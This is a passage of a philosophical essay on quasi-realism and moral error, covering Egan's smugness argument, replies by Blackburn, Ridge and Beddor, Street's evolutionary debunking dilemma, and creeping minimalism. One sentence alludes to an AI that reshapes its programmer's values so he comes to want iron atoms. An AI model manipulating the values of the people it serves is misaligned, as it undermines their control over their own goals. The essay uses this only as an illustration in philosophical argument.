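Blackburn adds an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Ava can use her admiration for coherence to examine her feelings about animals, and later use those feelings to ask whether she cares too much about coherence. But she can never examine all her attitudes at once from a standpoint outside them.

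### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that an account of this kind explains many of our doubts, but he thinks it breaks down for the most serious ones. He considers stable commitments, the moral views that would survive every change their holders would regard as an improvement. For example, perhaps no change that Ava would regard as an improvement could persuade her that torturing people for fun is permissible.

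Other people could have stable commitments that Ava rejects. Philosophers often use Gibbard's example of an imaginary Caligula who aims only to make others suffer as much as possible. His beliefs and desires fit together perfectly and he admires nothing that would lead him to reconsider, so his approval of torture is stable. Ava will still say that he is mistaken.

The argument then goes as follows.

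1. For Ava to think that one of her moral views might be mistaken is for her to think that some improvement might lead her to give it up.
2. If the view is stable, no improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. So she can't coherently think that a view of hers is both stable and mistaken.
4. She therefore knows in advance, without examining any of her views, that none of her stable ones is mistaken.
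5. She has no such guarantee about Caligula, because she judges his views by the qualities that she admires and not by those that he admires.
6. So there is a kind of moral error that other people can fall into and Ava can't.

Egan thinks this is the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid. It conflicts with the ordinary assumption that we can go wrong about morality in all the ways that others can. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, points out the further oddity that every other quasi-realist will claim the same guarantee for themselves.

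If the argument is right, Ava can still doubt any particular view of hers, since she may not know which of her views are stable, but she cannot think that she might have a false moral view that nothing she respects could ever correct.

Step 2 is more complicated than it looks, because an improvement may change what a person regards as an improvement. Bex-Priestley pictures a hall in which imaginary people stand in order of how well informed and how sensitive they are. He admires one of them, Irene, and would like to be where she is standing. But Irene may admire Jon, and Jon may admire Karen. This chain might end with somebody who is content to stay where she is, go on forever, or form a circle. It might also have several end points, if Irene admires two people who would lead her in different directions.

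So we need to know which standards decide whether a later change is an improvement. They could be the standards Ava has now, those she would have at the end, or those she would have at each stage. Ridge chooses the standards she would have at each stage, because only then would she have no rational way to abandon a stable view.

### What is an improvement and what Ava would call one

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had used "improvement" in two senses. Egan defined a stable view as one that survives every change its holder *would regard as* an improvement, but the contradiction in step 3 requires a view that survives every change that *is* an improvement. Blackburn distinguishes two principles, which he calls (M) and (I):

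- (M) If nothing that I could recognise as an improvement would undermine a view of mine, then the view is true.
- (I) If nothing that is an improvement would undermine a view of mine, then the view is true.

Blackburn accepts (I) but rejects (M), which Egan's argument requires. Principle (I) gives nobody a special position. If a view is false, Blackburn says, "an improvement is clearly on the cards, namely, replacing it with the truth", so nobody's false view survives every improvement. Caligula's approval of torture survives only the changes that he would welcome.

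Blackburn argues against (M) with the example of a dogmatist called Henry. Nothing that Henry would recognise as an improvement would change his opinions, but that is no reason to think them true. Blackburn himself could become like Henry. He imagines the Ghost of Christmas showing him a future self whom he abhors. That future self may be content with his opinions, but Blackburn doesn't have to trust them just because they will be his own.

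The Ghost points out that any trust Ava places in her present outlook doesn't extend to herself at other times. So the contrast is between her present self and everyone else, including her past and future selves, though Egan's argument gives the impression that it is between Ava and other people. Bex-Priestley, who thinks Egan's argument succeeds, agrees that he has to check his own past and future selves for signs of Caligula just as he would check a stranger.

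It is harder to say whether Ava can suspect that she is currently like Henry. Rejecting (M) gives her one way. She admires sensitivity, and she has probably noticed that insensitive people often mistake it for sentimentality. She can suspect herself of the same mistake. Perhaps some change would make her more sensitive and cure her of a false opinion, but she would always dismiss the change as sentimental. This thought combines an attitude with beliefs about her own psychology, without contradiction. A collector who wants only genuine Vermeers can likewise turn one down because he takes it for a fake.

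But this way of doubting herself relies on standards that Ava doesn't doubt. If a change would make her more sensitive, and she admires sensitivity, then her own standards favour the change even though she doesn't notice. Egan's argument works again if a stable view is one that survives every change her standards would favour if correctly applied, whether or not she notices. To doubt a stable view in this sense, she would have to suspect that the standards themselves are wrong and that no other standard she accepts would reveal it.

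### Why Blackburn won't define moral error

Blackburn admits that he isn't very forthcoming about what moral error *is*. He offers an account of the state of mind of a person who worries that she is in error, and he leaves the question of which views are errors to moral argument. He treats wrongness the same way.

Blackburn also has reason not to define a mistaken view as one that would not survive improvement. On that definition, if eating meat is wrong, it is wrong because improved people would go on condemning it, and he rejects such response-dependent views. He came close to one in *Spreading the Word*, where he suggested that the true moral commitments are those in a set of attitudes that nobody could improve any further. The suggestion is harmless if replacing a falsehood with a truth always counts as an improvement. But then it can't explain what truth is, because we need to know which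 commitments are true before we can tell which sets are the best.

Beddor finds a similar circularity in Blackburn's account of self-doubt. On that account, Ava doubts her opinion by wondering whether it would survive improvement. But if improvement includes getting rid of false opinions, she is only wondering whether her opinion is true, which is the thought the account was meant to explain.

Blackburn might answer that he never promised a definition. Köhler argued in 2015 that this isn't enough, because quasi-realists undertook to say what state of mind people express with each realist-sounding sentence, and Blackburn hasn't done this for "I might be stably mistaken". The state is easy to identify when Ava says the corresponding sentence about Caligula. She believes that he would keep his view through every change he counts as an improvement, and she approves of a standpoint from which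 he would drop it. Köhler thinks she can't be in this state about herself, because the standpoint she approves of is the one her own improvements lead to.

Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, is also dissatisfied with the idea that these are all moral questions. The puzzle was how an attitude could be correct at all. Someone who tells us to use moral argument to settle which attitudes are correct is telling us to form more attitudes, and this advice leaves Gamester feeling "none-the-wiser".

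### Would not and could not

Ridge tries to give Köhler what he asked for. He combines expressivism with the idea that a moral judgment has two parts, an attitude towards standards and an ordinary belief about what the acceptable standards require. When Ava says that she might be mistaken, her belief is roughly that her standards would allow her to drop her opinion given some possible evidence that she hasn't completely ruled out. Ridge counts both new facts and the results of reflection as evidence.

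He then compares this belief with the belief that her opinion is stable. You can consistently think that a pen *would* fall if you dropped it, and also that you *might* drop it and it not fall. The first thought is about what would happen in circumstances much like the present ones, while the second allows for anything you haven't ruled out with complete certainty, including a fairy who holds up the pen. In the same way, Ava can think that no improvement *would* change her mind, and that one still *could*.

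Ridge's own example is his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He can't imagine what would lead him to give up this belief, but he realises this may only show that his imagination is limited. He is very but not perfectly confident that a moral saint whose word he trusted would not tell him that pleasure is never good.

An opponent can strengthen the definition by calling a view hyper-stable if no possible series of improvements *could* overturn it. Ava would contradict herself if she said that a view of hers was hyper-stable but might be mistaken. Ridge accepts this but replies that she should never be certain that any substantial moral view of hers is hyper-stable. Some very able philosophers defend the error theory, which implies that even pleasure isn't good, and Ridge thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. Some Stoics and ascetics may also deny that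 pleasure is good. If Ava were certain anyway, she would be smug because of her certainty, not because of her expressivism.

Bex-Priestley thinks this confuses two faults. One is misplaced certainty that one will never change one's mind. The other, which Egan described, is thinking that one has a guarantee nobody else has. The second doesn't depend on the first, because Ava can be uncertain whether any of her views is stable and still ask what would follow if one were. According to Bex-Priestley, she has to accept what he calls the Anti-Realist Conditional: necessarily, if a judgment of mine is stable, then it is true. To deny it, she would have to think that a view might give way under some change she approves of and yet survive every change she considers an improvement. He takes these to be the same changes, so she would be contradicting herself. A realist can deny the conditional without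 contradiction, because she thinks that even the changes she admires might not lead her to the moral facts.

Ridge had considered a similar objection. He asked what he should think about a future in which one of his views had become hyper-stable, and answered that he would judge that future self by his present standards and find him too dogmatic. Much like Blackburn's Ghost, this is a good answer about the future, but it doesn't help with Bex-Priestley's conditional, which is about a view Ava holds now and which may already be stable without her knowing it.

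The conditional needs the stricter sense of "stable", which depends on whether a change meets Ava's standards. The looser sense depends on whether she would recognise the change as an improvement, and in that sense her worry about sentimentality is already a coherent denial of the conditional.

### Would the guarantee matter?

If quasi-realists have to accept this conditional, they also have to account for Caligula. Bex-Priestley gives Ava two options. She could decide that nobody's stable views are mistaken, either because even Caligula would eventually abandon his opinions by steps he endorsed, or because torture really is right for Caligula. Or she could admit that she has a guarantee against error that he lacks.

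Bex-Priestley chooses the last option and thinks that little follows from it. He still believes that any of his moral views might be false, and only has to add that he could in principle discover any mistake he has made. He doesn't think other people are worse placed to do this, because experience has taught him that their abilities are much like his, and he has never met anyone he thought was cut off from the truth. He remarks that ordinary people "do not think about the a priori". They assume, as he does, that they can go wrong in the same ways as the people they know.

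He nevertheless counts the result as a failure for quasi-realism as Blackburn first described it, since a realist can reject a moral claim that a quasi-realist can't. Whether it is a failure depends on whether the rejected claim belongs to ordinary morality. Horgan and Timmons (2015) hold that thoughts about this sort of error are metaethical, so a quasi-realist need not make sense of them. Another critic disagrees, and also objects to explaining self-doubt by the changes people approve of, a method he calls the approved change strategy. He thinks that even a sophisticated version commits expressivists to a moral theory on which right and wrong depend on what an ideal observer or adviser would say, although expressivism was supposed to leave such questions open.

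Horgan and Timmons have a point, since few people outside philosophy talk about stability. But Ridge suggests that someone might say she has excellent evidence for her opinion and doubts that further investigation will overturn it, yet supposes she might still be mistaken. This sounds quite normal and comes close to the disputed thought. If it is an ordinary thing to say about right and wrong, the quasi-realist has to be able to say it.

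### Smugness as a fault in conversation

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, asks what is bad about being smug. He imagines two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end, and who would still disagree if each became as well informed and imaginative as either could wish. People who have to live together need to discuss such disagreements. Smugness spoils the discussion, and so does being so timid about one's convictions that anyone can push one around. Lenman proposes a rule of reciprocity, that I should not demand more humility from you than I am prepared to show myself. A quasi-realist can follow this rule as well as anyone else.

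He adds that by talking to each other, we normally assume that talking might help. He thinks this assumption is usually right, because even serious moral disagreements take place against a huge background of agreement, and because real people are so badly informed that we can rarely be sure a disagreement would remain if they knew more.

Lenman explains well how Ava ought to treat people who eat meat, but she could be perfectly courteous to them and still have no way of thinking that she is the one who is cut off from the truth. His position also runs into trouble with what he calls the Others, rational beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and rather horrible. He sees no point in saying that they are wrong. He says they are "just very different" and compares our horror at them to our horror at an earthquake. He thinks this is enough objectivity for any practical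 purpose. But a quasi-realist who says that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it has already judged imaginary people who are at least as distant as the Others. It would be strange for her to withhold the same judgment from the Others just because we will never have to live with them.

Gamester also wants to remove the asymmetry between Ava and other people, but without refusing to judge. He argues that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, there may be no determinate answer to the question that divides them. He compares such questions to borderline cases. It is permissible to tap a stranger on the shoulder to get his attention, and it is wrong to punch him, but some degrees of force in between are neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong, and no further inquiry would settle them. If Ava and a reasonable meat-eater had both improved as far as their standards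 could take them and still disagreed, neither would be making the mistake that Egan described, and she would have no advantage over him.

This treats Ava and the meat-eater equally, but each thinks that there is an answer and that they have it, and neither would be happy to learn that the question resembles asking whether a certain shade is red or orange. The proposal also doesn't apply to Caligula, whose outlook nobody calls reasonable, so there Ava keeps her guarantee and he has none. Perhaps she needn't be embarrassed about that. Lenman says he rarely thinks he may be mistaken in believing that wanton cruelty is wrong, and he doesn't consider this a fault. Chamberlain goes further in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*. We refuse to doubt some moral claims even when we believe that many people reject them, and he argues that quasi-realists can explain why this is often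 rational, whereas realists can't.

However, refusing to doubt that cruelty is wrong is different from being unable to doubt it. Lenman himself points out that many people in history have held terrible moral beliefs just as confidently. By their own standards, they would have had the same guarantee that Ava has by hers.

### Doubt as a lack of certainty

Unlike everyone who tries to repair Blackburn's account, Beddor doesn't connect Ava's doubts with what might change her mind. He thinks "might" works the same way in moral sentences as in others. Someone who says that it might be raining expresses some degree of confidence that it is raining, rather than describing anybody's information. So when Ava says that she believes eating meat is wrong but might be mistaken, she reports her belief and expresses some confidence that eating meat isn't wrong. This is consistent, because people can believe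 things without being certain of them.

He also repeats Schroeder's objection to the older account. On that account, "it might not be wrong to eat meat" means the same as "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal judge". But expressivists insist that "it is not wrong to eat meat" and "I would not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal judge" have different meanings. It would be surprising if adding "might" to both made them equivalent.

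On Beddor's proposal, Ava can have the thought that Egan said she couldn't. She can say, "Even if my opinion survived every improvement in my information, sensitivity and imagination, it might be mistaken." She is imagining a case in which her opinion has survived all this, and expressing less than complete confidence in it for that case. She hasn't contradicted herself, so step 3 of Egan's argument fails. She can't say, "I'm rationally certain that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken." However, the same kind of statement about rain sounds just as odd, and realists can't say such things either.

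The proposal works only if expressivists can explain what it is to be more or less confident of a moral view. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they can't. Moral judgments vary both in how confident a person is and in how wrong the act seems, since one person may be almost sure that eating meat is slightly wrong and another may half suspect that it is very wrong. If a moral judgment were simply a feeling of disapproval, its strength could represent only one of these. Beddor answers that judging an act wrong involves planning to blame people for it. The severity of the blame corresponds to how wrong the act seems, and the firmness of the plan to how confident the person is. On one theory he discusses, we measure the firmness of a plan by how often, across a range of relevant circumstances, the person would show the dispositions that go with having it. Simon Goldstein has argued that a rational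 person's degrees of planning would then obey the laws of probability, as degrees of belief should. Beddor admits that much of that argument is open to debate.

He also has to explain why Ava hesitates when she has nothing left to learn. He compares her to someone who knows everything relevant about being a surgeon and being a philosopher but still feels torn between the two careers. The comparison is imperfect, because that person may think either career would be fine, whereas Ava thinks she may be getting something wrong. Minimalism about truth can explain this thought. Ava accepts that if eating meat isn't wrong, then her opinion is mistaken. So whatever confidence she has that eating meat isn't wrong is also confidence that she is mistaken.

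Beddor discusses a harder case. It seems possible to say, "I fully plan to blame people who eat meat, but I'm not sure that eating meat is wrong," but on his account this should be incoherent. He doubts that it makes clear sense, and he points out that "I fully disapprove of eating meat, but I'm not sure that it's wrong" sounds at least as coherent, so every expressivist has the same problem. That is a fair defence of his proposal against other expressivists, but it will not reassure someone who is undecided about expressivism.

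The dispute therefore depends mainly on step 1 of Egan's argument. If doubting a moral view always means thinking that some improvement might dislodge it, Bex-Priestley is right. Blackburn's distinction between (M) and (I) would then let Ava suspect that she fails to live up to her standards, but not that the standards as a whole have misled her. If doubt can simply be a lack of full commitment, she can suspect both. Ridge's reply also assumes that people can be more or less confident of fundamental moral claims, and he acknowledges that he has reduced two problems for expressivists to one. They now most need to explain these degrees of confidence, which Smith said they couldn't do.

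If quasi-realists can explain the thought, Ava can think that one of her deepest approvals would survive every improvement she admires and still be mistaken. Anyone who distrusts an AI aimed at idealized approval needs to be able to think this. Ava can think it about any of her deepest approvals, and she can be fairly confident that it is true of at least one, just as an author who believes each sentence in her book can expect the book to contain an error. But she can't keep those approvals while being confident that most of them are mistaken, because losing that much confidence in an approval means giving it up.

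## If goodness does not depend on our attitudes, why trust them?

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, argues that quasi-realists should already have lost that much confidence. If what is good doesn't depend on our attitudes, we need some reason to think our attitudes are a guide to it. Street thinks that, given what we know about evolution, nobody who believes in this independence can give such a reason.

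### A dilemma about evolution

Street (2006) first used the argument against realists, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. The argument starts from the premise that evolution has greatly shaped what people value. Natural selection can explain, for example, why people value their own survival and think they should return favours. Our ancestors who made these judgments were more likely to act on them, and so left more descendants. The judgments spread because of the behaviour they led to, and would have spread just as well if they had been false.

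A realist has to say how evolution's influence on our moral judgments relates to the moral facts she believes in. If she says that evolution pushed our judgments towards those facts, then according to Street she must claim that our ancestors left more descendants because their moral judgments were true. Street considers this poor science because it adds moral facts that a simpler explanation does without, and leaves unclear how those facts helped anyone to survive.

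The realist could say instead that evolution pushed our judgments in directions that had nothing to do with the facts. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if most of those judgments were true because, as Street writes, "the independent normative truth could be anything". ("Normative" truths concern what people ought to do or have reason to do.) The realist would have to conclude that our moral judgments are probably badly mistaken.

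Street finds this conclusion unacceptable and infers that moral truths depend on our attitudes. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) points out that Street dismisses moral scepticism without arguing against it. So she has shown at most that either the sceptic is right or moral truths depend on our attitudes.

### Ann and Ben

Expressivists might expect to escape this dilemma, since their theory contains no separate moral reality that our judgments could fail to match. In a 2011 paper subtitled *Why Quasi-Realists Can't Have It Both Ways*, Street argues that they lose this advantage when they accept the mind-independence claim. She imagines two people, Ann and Ben, who have different moral standards but both say there are independent moral truths.

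Blackburn's example is kicking dogs. Ben is soft-hearted and thinks it would be wrong even if we all approved of it. Ann grew up in a less sentimental culture and thinks it would be fine even if we all condemned it. They disagree about dogs but agree that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks.

Street calls what Ann and Ben agree about "the independent normative truth as such". Since their standards are so different, neither can explain this shared idea by listing the things they condemn. Each can therefore ask whether evolution pushed their own standards towards the independent truth or somewhere else, so the expressivist faces the same dilemma as the realist. Street doesn't dispute that an expressivist can make sense of the mind-independence claim, but she argues that an expressivist can make equally good sense of the objections to it.

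She also thinks Blackburn's comparison with sailors rebuilding their ship at sea does not help. People can use some of their values to correct others, but if evolution gave them thoroughly bad values, they will end up with bad values that are more coherent.

### Tripping over logs

Evolution shaped our eyesight too, and few people conclude that they can't trust their eyes. Street thinks eyesight differs from our attitudes because its evolutionary explanation shows why it helped our ancestors to see what was really there. People who can't tell where the logs and the predators are will trip over the logs and meet the predators. If someone asks Street how she knows that bumping into things is harmful, she can cite her own experience of tripping over a log.

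People who judge that survival is valuable take more care and tend to leave more descendants, but this would be true whether or not survival had any value. The evolutionary explanation of why we value survival therefore doesn't imply that we are right to value it.

Street admits that the defence of eyesight is ultimately circular, because we rely on our senses when we learn about logs and predators. She contrasts it with a trivially circular defence, in which a woman looks round her study and sees six chairs, a laptop and a table. The woman notes that evolution gave her the eyesight with which she saw them, and concludes, without good reason, that evolution has made her eyesight reliable. Street thinks people argue in the same way when they defend their values by naming some good things and observing that evolution taught us to value them.

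### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn agrees that evolution and culture formed our moral sentiments, and notes that Hume said much the same about gratitude, resentment and love. But he objects to Street's argument from the agreement between Ann and Ben. He thinks each of them is only judging imagined worlds by their present feelings, so they share only the belief that some things would be wrong even if people approved of them.

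He compares Ann and Ben to two people who agree that John said something true at breakfast but disagree about what it was. Their agreement doesn't commit them to a further thing, the truth as such, that John might have said without anyone being able to recognise it. In the same way, Ann and Ben's agreement doesn't entitle anyone to the idea of a moral truth that might lie beyond all our standards.

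Blackburn calls belief in such a truth Cartesian realism, after René Descartes, who imagined a demon deceiving him about everything. Philosophers once argued that because any one of our perceptions might be an illusion, all of them might be. Blackburn thinks Street makes a similar leap, from thinking we could have had a particular wrong attitude to thinking every attitude we have might be wrong. Quasi-realists set out to justify only what people want to keep in everyday moral thought, not everything an extreme realist might say.

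On this view, we find out whether evolution served us well by judging the attitudes it gave us against the values we have. Blackburn is practically certain that happiness is better than misery. Evolution led him to value happiness more, so in this instance it led him to a truth. He says the same about sympathy, and he would also stand by fairness and the ability to keep promises. He wouldn't stand by all his evolved attitudes, since most people have a side they regret. Friedrich Nietzsche seems to have thought sympathy a bad thing, and Blackburn can try to imagine being wrong about it himself, but the most he can do with that thought is worry about it for a while.

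Street's advice is also odd from Blackburn's point of view. If the mind-independence claim is a moral claim, then to avoid scepticism a quasi-realist would have to change her moral views and stop thinking that a world where people enjoyed cruelty to animals would be worse.

### Does Street's own view escape?

Street is a constructivist, so she thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own evaluative attitudes. Blackburn argues that she faces the same problem. Street allows that people can correct their moral mistakes by reflecting, so she must accept that an act may be wrong even if a group that hasn't reflected enough thinks otherwise. If accepting such a claim commits Ann and Ben to a truth beyond all standards, it commits Street to one too.

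This argument is too quick, because Street can reply that her kind of independence is limited. On her view, an act can be wrong without the group noticing, but only because its wrongness follows from other things the group's members value. Ben, by contrast, thinks that kicking dogs would be wrong even if nothing in anybody's values counted against it.

Berker makes a stronger case against Street. On Street's view, roughly, a person has conclusive reason to do something if she judges that she does and doing it doesn't conflict with her deeper judgments. This explains why her judgments about her own reasons are mostly true, however evolution shaped them. But she also judges what other people have reason to do, and the truth of those judgments depends on their attitudes rather than her own. Since these truths are independent of her mind, Street has to explain why the person is any good at recognising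 them.

The woman could work out other people's reasons from their attitudes if she knew that reasons depend on attitudes in the way Street says. But evolution may have distorted the thinking that led her to that theory. Street replies that even an alien with completely different values could reach the theory by the same arguments, because those arguments don't rely on any particular values. Berker doubts this. The theory seems to imply that a perfectly coherent Caligula has reason to torture people for fun, and Street has written an article to make this easier to accept. An alien who was surer that Caligula has no such reason than of anything in Street's arguments would not need to accept the theory.

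### Gibbard and Dreier

Gibbard replied to Street in the same volume, in *How Much Realism?* (2011), by distinguishing two kinds of realism about independent moral facts. A vast realist holds these facts to the same standards as facts about our surroundings, so we can know them only if science can explain how we came to track them. Gibbard grants Street that this view leads to scepticism. A tempered realist thinks that some moral facts are independent of our minds but that we can know them without such an explanation. She also denies that the most basic moral truths could be beyond our reach. Gibbard thinks a quasi-realist need only sound like a tempered realist.

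The obvious objection is that Gibbard has lowered the standards by exactly the amount needed to avoid the dilemma, and it's hard to think of other facts independent of our attitudes that get this treatment. But an expressivist has a better excuse than a realist would, because if judging an act wrong is planning rather than detecting something, we shouldn't expect a scientific account of how we detect wrongness.

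In *Quasi-Realism and the Problem of Unexplained Coincidence*, James Dreier (2012) asks whether quasi-realists have to explain why our moral beliefs generally agree with the moral truth. Suppose someone disapproves of cruelty before anyone uses words like "true" and "fact" in moral talk. Her disapproval isn't an attempt to match anything, so there is no match to explain. Quasi-realists then introduce these words in their minimal senses. The words provide new ways to express the same attitudes, and it would be surprising if they created a coincidence.

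Dreier wasn't entirely happy with this argument, and Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, rejects it. Minimalism lets us call moral attitudes beliefs, and to believe something is to think it true. So if a quasi-realist says that her moral beliefs are mostly true, we can ask how that came about.

Sinclair and Chamberlain (2022), in *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism*, agree with Golub but refine his point. Having an attitude is different from endorsing it. Someone's brain chemistry might make her feel a contempt for strangers that she rejects. On a quasi-realist account, thinking an attitude true means endorsing it, so it is a real question why the attitudes we end up with should deserve endorsement.

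Blackburn's list of successes doesn't fully answer this question. He can say that valuing happiness is right for one reason and valuing sympathy for another, but Sinclair and Chamberlain want to know why a particular way of forming moral beliefs works, including for beliefs that nobody has formed yet. They explain the success of well-informed, impartial reflection in three steps. Whether an act is right or wrong depends on features such as the pain it causes. Reflection generally makes us aware of those features, and once we are aware of them, we generally respond to them as we should.

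The first step is a moral claim, and the other two are partly claims about psychology that could turn out false. Impartial reflection might, for instance, hide what it is like to live through something. So the explanation doesn't guarantee that reflection works. Sinclair and Chamberlain consider this an advantage over constructivism, which holds that some method is guaranteed to give the right results because its results make moral claims true.

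Realists have offered similar explanations, and Berker shows why they involve no coincidence. If you tell a friend that you intend to stay at home tomorrow, she will believe that you'll be at home, and you will be. Your intention explains both her belief and your being at home, though neither causes the other. Similarly, the harm that wounds do may explain both why evolution made us think we should avoid them and why we should avoid them.

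### Is the answer circular?

These replies all use moral judgments to show that we can trust our moral judgments. Ann could do the same by saying that her upbringing saved her from a foolish concern for dogs. Yudkowsky's programmer, once the AI has made him want iron atoms, could thank it for showing him their value. Almost anyone with a settled outlook will approve of the influences that produced it, so this approval gives an outsider no reason to share the outlook.

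Berker thinks this problem is very general and has little to do with evolution. We can't show that any of our basic ways of finding things out is reliable without relying on it. He imagines a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. Halfway through, we read that people carefully checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. That gives us no reason to trust the book. He thinks Street's story about logs is no better as a defence of eyesight, since we learned about logs by looking at them. We would face the same problem if we had all come into existence five minutes ago, and he suspects it has no satisfactory solution.

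Our values can count against some of what evolution gave us, which makes the circularity less serious. Berker recommends going through our judgments one at a time. We may decide that evolution led us to a truth when it made us think that we should avoid pain, and that it misled us when it made us think that incest is inherently wrong. Someone who finds that she cares less about suffering when the victims are foreigners, and learns that this indifference once helped small groups to compete, has good reason to distrust it. She can reach this verdict because the indifference conflicts with her other values. She could not use her values to reject all of them at once, but eyesight has the same limit, since an optician can show you that your eyes are bad only if you trust what you see of the results.

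Street is still right that the two cases differ. If two people disagree about whether there is a log on the path, one of them may trip over it, but the wrongness of kicking dogs has no comparable effect on someone who denies it. Ann can know exactly how much the dog suffers and still not care, and then Ben can only offer her other moral considerations. This is a serious difficulty for someone who thinks that moral judgments detect independent facts, but less serious for a quasi-realist, who never thought that they did. Her circular answer explains why she may go on trusting most of her values after learning where they came from, but it can't show Ann, or anyone else who doesn't share those values, that they are the right ones.

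### How far goodness can lie from approval

Blackburn's reply limits what a quasi-realist can mean when she says that goodness doesn't depend on our attitudes. She can say that the whole human race might come to approve of something bad, and that it approves of bad things now, partly because of evolution. If expressivists can explain degrees of confidence, she can also answer Egan by doubting a conviction that would survive every change she would count as an improvement.

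The quasi-realist can make little sense of the idea that all our values might be mistaken together, so that suffering is the best thing there is and none of our objections to it matter. To find this at all likely, she would need a reason to believe it, and any reason she found persuasive would draw on the values she was trying to doubt. "Suffering is good" is not a contradiction, and she may not be perfectly certain that it is false. But Street needs to show more than that such possibilities can be described without contradiction. As Berker notes, we can also describe countless ways in which causes might have worked, and nobody concludes from this that we have probably misunderstood what predators do.

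A quasi-realist can say out of general humility that our approval might miss what is good, since nobody gets everything right. To say that it probably does miss something, she has to point to suffering we ignore, people we overlook, or some other failing that her own values allow her to recognise.

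## How does the quasi-realist's claim differ from the realist's?

The realist and the quasi-realist can both say that we fail to approve of something good, and that it would still be good if nobody ever approved of it. They can also give the same reasons, such as suffering we have ignored or people we have overlooked, so it is hard to see what they disagree about.

### Creeping minimalism

Ayer was easy to tell apart from a realist because he denied that moral judgments are true. An expressivist who accepts minimalism about truth gives up that denial and then others, which makes it hard to tell expressivism from realism. James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Björnsson sets out the steps in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*. In everyday speech, to believe something is to take it to be true, so moral judgments are beliefs.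 To describe something is to say something about it that can be true or false, so calling cruelty wrong describes it. A belief corresponds to the facts if things are as the believer takes them to be, so the belief that cruelty is wrong corresponds to the facts if cruelty is wrong. The expressivist then accepts the same sentences that philosophers have used to define realism.

The quasi-realist can't distinguish her claim from the realist's by saying that moral judgments move us to act, because a realist can agree. A realist can hold that the belief that cruelty is wrong both describes cruelty and turns us against it.

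Dreier thought the difference lay in how the two sides explain what it is to have a moral belief. As Golub puts it in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists explain this by appealing to moral facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to attitudes that resemble desires. Suppose Ben believes that kicking dogs is wrong. Dreier is asking what having this belief consists in, not what caused it. A realist will say that Ben takes kicking dogs to have a certain property, wrongness. An expressivist will say that he disapproves of kicking dogs. She can add that his belief is true and that wrongness is a property, but she doesn't need wrongness to explain what it is to have the belief.

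This proposal has trouble with Mackie, who wasn't an expressivist but couldn't use moral facts to explain what moral beliefs are, because he thought there were none. Simpson (2017) therefore suggests that expressivists differ from others in leaving representation, and anything it might be reduced to, out of the explanation. This correctly excludes Mackie, who thought that people who call cruelty wrong represent it as having a property that nothing has. Dreier later objected that minimalists might leave representation out of their explanation of all language, which would make them expressivists even about the colour of grass. Blackburn avoids this result only if he can work out his more substantial notion of representation, which he regarded as unfinished.

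### Is the quasi-realist pretending?

In *Quasi-Realism is Fictionalism* (2005), David Lewis supposed that Blackburn's programme had succeeded perfectly, so that a quasi-realist could repeat everything a realist says. He concluded that she would still differ from the realist because she was making believe. Fictionalists openly recommend such make-believe. Joyce, for example, suggested in 2001 that we should go on saying that eating people is wrong, but admit, if pressed in a philosophy seminar, that we are only pretending to assert it.

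Lewis's argument that Blackburn must be making believe he is a realist looks too quick. Lewis reasons that Blackburn wants to say what the realist says, so he must either be a realist or make believe that he is one, and he isn't a realist because he wants to avoid the realist's mistakes. Jenkins replied that this overlooks expressivism, on which "eating people is wrong" neither reports a moral fact nor pretends to. Blackburn rejected the fictionalist label for much the same reason, since he doesn't think the sentence is false and he means it when he says it. Fictionalists also distinguish the two views. Nolan, Restall and West (2005), in *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest*, present fictionalism as a rival to quasi-realism with most of its advantages and few of its faults.

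Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, argues that Lewis made no such blunder. Lewis used "moral realism" for a particular theory, that there are properties we can detect, and that detecting them inevitably evokes in us an attitude for or against whatever has them. Blackburn's whole approach starts from the thought that this theory is false. But he accepts four claims that seem to add up to it:

- Eating people has the property of being wrong.
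- Whether something is wrong doesn't depend on us or our attitudes.
- We can recognise that an act is wrong.
- Anyone who recognises that an act is wrong is inevitably against it.

A quasi-realist could refuse to draw the conclusion, but then she no longer says everything the realist says. She could accept the conclusion and give up the account of moral judgment that made her a quasi-realist. Or she could repeat the conclusion and admit, among philosophers, that she doesn't believe it. Schwarz thinks Lewis recommended this last option. If so, the quasi-realist only pretends to believe a theory of morality, and her moral judgments, such as those about cannibalism, are still sincere.

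Blackburn would refuse to draw the conclusion. He wants to vindicate our moral practice, not every theory philosophers have built on it. Schwarz answers that the two are hard to separate when the theory seems to follow from the practice, and that quasi-realists have worked hard to show that ordinary logic applies to moral sentences. One of his readers suggested that quasi-realists need a logic strong enough for Geach's argument about the little brother but too weak for this one, but didn't know whether Blackburn's logic meets both conditions.

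Perhaps Blackburn doesn't need a special logic. The fourth claim is that people who recognise an act as wrong are against it. Lewis's theory is that detecting the wrongness comes first and *evokes* their opposition, and the four claims don't include this. A quasi-realist can say that to recognise that kicking dogs is wrong is to notice the pain and disapprove, so the opposition is part of the recognition. She can then accept all four claims and deny Lewis's theory without pretending. However, people also say that they disapprove of things because they have seen that those things are wrong, and Berker has already shown how hard it is for expressivists to explain such sentences. Her denial is also about what explains what, so she is relying on the kind of difference that Dreier proposed.

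### What the realist adds

Robust realists think that moral properties exist, that they can't be reduced to properties described in non-moral terms, that they lie beyond the reach of the sciences, and that they don't depend on anyone's actual or hypothetical responses. A quasi-realist can agree with all these claims by treating them as moral claims and remarks about moral words. If there were no other way to understand them, the robust realist couldn't state her disagreement with the quasi-realist.

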